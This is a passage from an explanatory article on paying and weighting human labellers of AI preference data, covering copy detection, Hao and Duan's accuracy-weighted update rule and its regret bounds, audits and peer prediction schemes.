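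The method will probably work less well in practice, for two reasons. First, it works best if the organiser samples the same model that the copiers use, and real copiers can choose from many. Second, the models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open ones, and a newer model that predicts human preferences better would leave less agreement among honest labellers that its answer doesn't already explain. Even in the simulation, some real labellers scored below the average cheater, so a low score is a reason to check someone's work more closely, not to withhold their pay.

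### Rewarding accuracy when the truth comes out later

Detection is only necessary because the reward favours agreement. If the organiser eventually learns the right answers, they can reward accuracy instead. Hao and Duan propose a rule that does this without money. Every labeller starts with a weight of 1, and the system adopts the weighted average of the reports. After each round, it updates each labeller's weight:

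new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

The error is the difference between the labeller's report and the truth, which is 1 if the first answer was better and 0 if it wasn't. The step size α is a small positive number that sets how quickly weights change. With α = 0.1, a labeller who reports 0.9 keeps 99.9% of their weight if the truth is 1, but only 91.9% if it is 0.

Suppose a labeller believes there is a 70% chance the first answer is better. The table shows what they can expect from three reports.

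| Report | Squared error if the truth is 1 (70%) | Squared error if the truth is 0 (30%) | Expected squared error | Expected factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.979 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.970 |

For any belief p and report r, the expected squared error is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The labeller can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when r equals p. Because the factors multiply, a lie in one round also lowers the weight in every later round. The other labellers' reports don't appear in the formula, so nobody gains by matching them, and a common report that people don't believe is no longer an equilibrium.

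Hao and Duan prove that a popular alternative update, called Hedge, rewards exaggeration. Hedge multiplies each weight by e^(−η × squared error), where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, a labeller with a belief of 0.7 does best to report about 0.81. With a learning rate of 0.1, the best report is only about 0.71.

Hao and Duan's own rule makes exact truth-telling the best choice only for labellers who want to maximise their absolute weight. But a labeller's influence depends on their share of the total weight, which also depends on how much weight the others lose. Suppose two labellers have equal weights, α is 0.1 and one of them reports 1. If the other has a belief of 0.7 and cares about their share after this round, their best report is about 0.69. This is because the first labeller loses weight if the truth is 0, so a smaller error in that case raises the second labeller's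 share slightly more. The distortion is tiny in this example, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

The rule also needs a correct answer to compare reports with. In the 2024 version, the system used its customers' experience to judge which answer was better. The 2026 version focuses on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a road was congested. The platform can look that up later in data from nearly 40,000 detectors in California's roads. Such questions suit the rule better, because customers may disagree about two essays as much as the labellers did.

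### Regret

Hao and Duan judge a rule by its regret, which is the total squared error of the numbers it adopts minus the total squared error of the most accurate single labeller in hindsight. If regret is linear, it keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds T, and the average gap per round never fades. For N labellers, they prove that their rule's regret is at most

3 × √(T × ln N / 2)

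if the step size is α = (2/3) × √(2 × ln N / T). This grows with the square root of T, so four times as many rounds halve the limit on average regret.

The proof compares two limits on the labellers' total weight. The total shrinks quickly if the labellers who hold most of it make large errors. But it can never be smaller than the weight of the best labeller, which shrinks slowly. So the heavily weighted labellers can't be much worse than the best one for long. The formula for α balances two problems: a small α makes the system slow to find the best labeller, and a large α makes the weights change too much after a single round.

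For five labellers, the guarantee works out as follows:

| Rounds | Step size α | Limit on total regret | Limit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.053 | 60 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | 0.0053 | 602 | 0.012 |

A system that ignored all reports and always adopted 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.25 per round. The guarantee for 20 rounds is weaker than that, so it is of little use in the first few months of a project with weekly updates.

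A more accurate newcomer may also have to wait a long time to overtake an established labeller. Hao and Duan show that this takes at most ln(weight ratio)/(α × accuracy gap) rounds. If α is 0.053, the established labeller has ten times the newcomer's weight, and the newcomer's squared error is lower by 0.1, the limit is about 430 rounds, or more than eight years of weekly updates.

### Why the median's regret is linear

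Hao and Duan prove that the median has linear regret by constructing a case in which one labeller is always exactly right and the median has a squared error of at least ½ on every question. The gap between their total errors therefore grows by at least ½ per question.

A squared error of ½ means the median is about 0.71 away from the truth. When the truth is 1, at least three of five labellers must report less than 0.3, and they must be this wrong on every question. The proof is correct, and it shows that the median can't learn to give more weight to accurate labellers. But it compares a mostly wrong group with a perfect labeller, so it doesn't show how well the median works with ordinary groups.

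The median can even have negative regret. Suppose five labellers are each independently right 80% of the time and report 0.8 for the answer they think is better. Each has an average squared error of 0.16. The median favours the better answer about 94% of the time, and its average squared error is 0.075. A plain average of the reports has an error of 0.114, and Hao and Duan's rule would stay close to that as long as the labellers' weights remained similar. Accuracy weighting therefore helps most when labellers differ a lot in skill, while the median does well when they are about equally good and make different mistakes.

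These figures assume honest reports, which a reward for being at the median discourages.

### The 2026 experiments

Hao and Duan simulated five workers answering 20 questions per round for 500 rounds. The best worker's reports were within 0.1 of the truth, while the other four workers' reports were off by about 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. By the end, the best worker had over 90% of the total weight. In a harder version, the system could ask only one worker per round, chosen at random according to the weights. The best worker's chance of selection rose to nearly 80% over 2,500 rounds.

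This simulation is close to the case in the proof. The median worker is off by about 0.6, a squared error of about 0.36, so the median does worse than always adopting 0.5. Almost any method that learns from past accuracy would beat the median here.

In the second experiment, Hao and Duan fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to say whether a radio channel was busy or idle, using a dataset of about 500,000 Wi-Fi transmissions. Over 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test questions, they used different rules to combine the sensors' reports and trained the model on the results. Their own rule had the highest win rate at every model size. The median came second, ahead of Hedge, expectation-maximisation and two other methods. Their rule also beat the median with 5, 15 and 25 reporters, although it did slightly worse with more reporters because it took longer to find the best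 ones.

However, a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate model. The win rate is the share of test questions that the trained model gets right and the original GPT-2 gets wrong, and it ignores questions that only the original model gets right. If the original model is right 60% of the time, a model that always gives the opposite answer has a win rate of 40%, although its accuracy has fallen to 40%.

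Hao and Duan attribute Hedge's poor result to untruthful reports, but this seems doubtful. Hedge averages the errors within a round before it changes the weights, so exaggerating gains almost nothing when each round has many independent questions. Even with only 20 questions per round and a learning rate of 0.053, the best report for a belief of 0.7 is 0.7002.

### When the check itself is sometimes wrong

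Road detectors fail and records contain mistakes, so Hao and Duan also consider a truth signal that is wrong with probability ε. A labeller with belief p then does best to report (1 − 2ε)p + ε, which predicts the signal rather than the truth and differs from p by at most ε. If the signal is wrong 10% of the time, someone who believes 0.7 should report 0.66, and someone who believes 1 should report 0.9.

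Average regret rises by at most 2ε, where ε is the error rate. With 10% errors, the increase could be as large as 0.2, which is a lot when always adopting 0.5 gives a loss of only 0.25. The actual increase may be much smaller.

The result requires the errors to be independent of the labellers' reports. A broken road detector probably meets this condition. A check that relies on an AI model may not, because labellers who copy the same model would share its mistakes and receive more weight as a result.

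### When nobody learns the truth

For many questions about AI answers, no truth ever arrives. The table compares three ways of paying people in that case.

| Payment | What it assumes | Uninformative equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | People are willing to be honest and careful without a reward for it | All of them remain, but nobody earns more by joining one |
| Random audits | An expert can judge some items, and raters can't tell which | None, if pay depends only on the audits and the bonus covers the effort |
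| Multi-task peer prediction | There are many similar items, and raters treat them all the same way | They remain, but pay nothing |

Flat pay produced far more honest reports than peer prediction in the Halloween experiment, but reporting a piece of candy takes no effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that preference annotators will naturally answer at random to save effort if no one monitors them. It treats this as a contract design problem in which the annotator chooses how carefully to work after the contract is set.

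**Audits.** Suppose reading an essay carefully takes effort that a rater values at 20p, and raises their chance of matching an expert's verdict from 50% to 90%. The organiser has an expert check 5% of the essays and pays a bonus for each match. Careful reading then raises the rater's expected pay by 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% of the bonus, so the bonus must be more than £10 to make the effort worthwhile. A careful rater would earn it on only 4.5% of essays, so the average cost would be about 45p per essay, plus the expert's time.

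Audits are less effective if the organiser adds them to a reward for matching the median. If all five raters report 7 and each gets £2 for matching the median, a rater who knows the right score is 5 gives up £2 by saying so. With a 5% chance of an audit, the bonus for a correct report would have to be more than £40 to make up for this, so dropping the reward for matching is cheaper.

Audits on matters of taste have the same problem as gold labels, because raters have a reason to guess what the expert likes. Audits are much better suited to checking an answer for outright factual errors than to judging its tone.

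**Multi-task peer prediction** pays raters according to the bonus and penalty described above. If everyone else reports 7 for every item, a rater's expected score is zero whatever they report, so nobody gains by switching to another report. Such a collapse is still an equilibrium, but raters earn less than they would if everyone reported honestly, as long as honest raters agree more on the same item than on different ones.

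Other untruthful equilibria can pay as much as honesty. If everyone reports good answers as "bad" and bad answers as "good", they agree exactly as often as if they had all been honest. Kong and colleagues note that an early scheme of this kind, by Dasgupta and Ghosh, has an untruthful equilibrium that pays as much as honesty, and that a later one, by Kamble and colleagues, has some that pay more. A few items with known answers would expose swapped labels, but some of these equilibria are harder to detect.

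Copying an AI model is the more practical threat, because people can do it without an agreement and the ordinary score may reward it more than honest work. Zhang and colleagues' adjusted score removes most of this advantage when people either work honestly or copy. It doesn't guarantee the same when people form their own opinion first and then combine it with the model's answer, for example by reporting "toxic" if either one is "toxic". They found that separate answers from one model remain correlated even after the adjustment, so such strategies may still work. They conclude that catching arbitrary cheating may require checking many answers against the truth.

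**A small chance of honesty.** In *Epistemological Mechanism Design*, Matsushima and Noda (2020) prove a more optimistic result for people who all know the truth. Each person reports probabilities for the possible answers and loses money according to the squared distance between their report and the others'. Any common report is an equilibrium if it is common knowledge that everyone is selfish, but otherwise the only equilibrium is for everyone to report the truth, even if any preference for honesty is tiny.

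Suppose each labeller thinks any other labeller has a 10% chance of being honest, and honest labellers put 0.01 more probability on the right answer than they expect from the others. If everyone expects an average of 0.5, selfish labellers report 0.5 and honest ones report 0.51, so the average is 0.501. Selfish labellers who realise this report 0.501, honest ones then report 0.511, and the average keeps rising until everyone reports the truth.

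A slight preference for honesty was useless when only the exact median earned a reward, because anyone who left the common report lost their whole share. Here, someone who moves 0.01 away loses almost nothing, so the same preference can draw reports towards the truth. But people who start at 0.5 need about 500 steps of this reasoning to get there, and few labellers will go beyond the first two or three. In the 1991 experiment, the groups that faced only a squared penalty stayed at their first median, although they had no truth to move towards. An organiser who hopes for this effect should still include some items with known answers.
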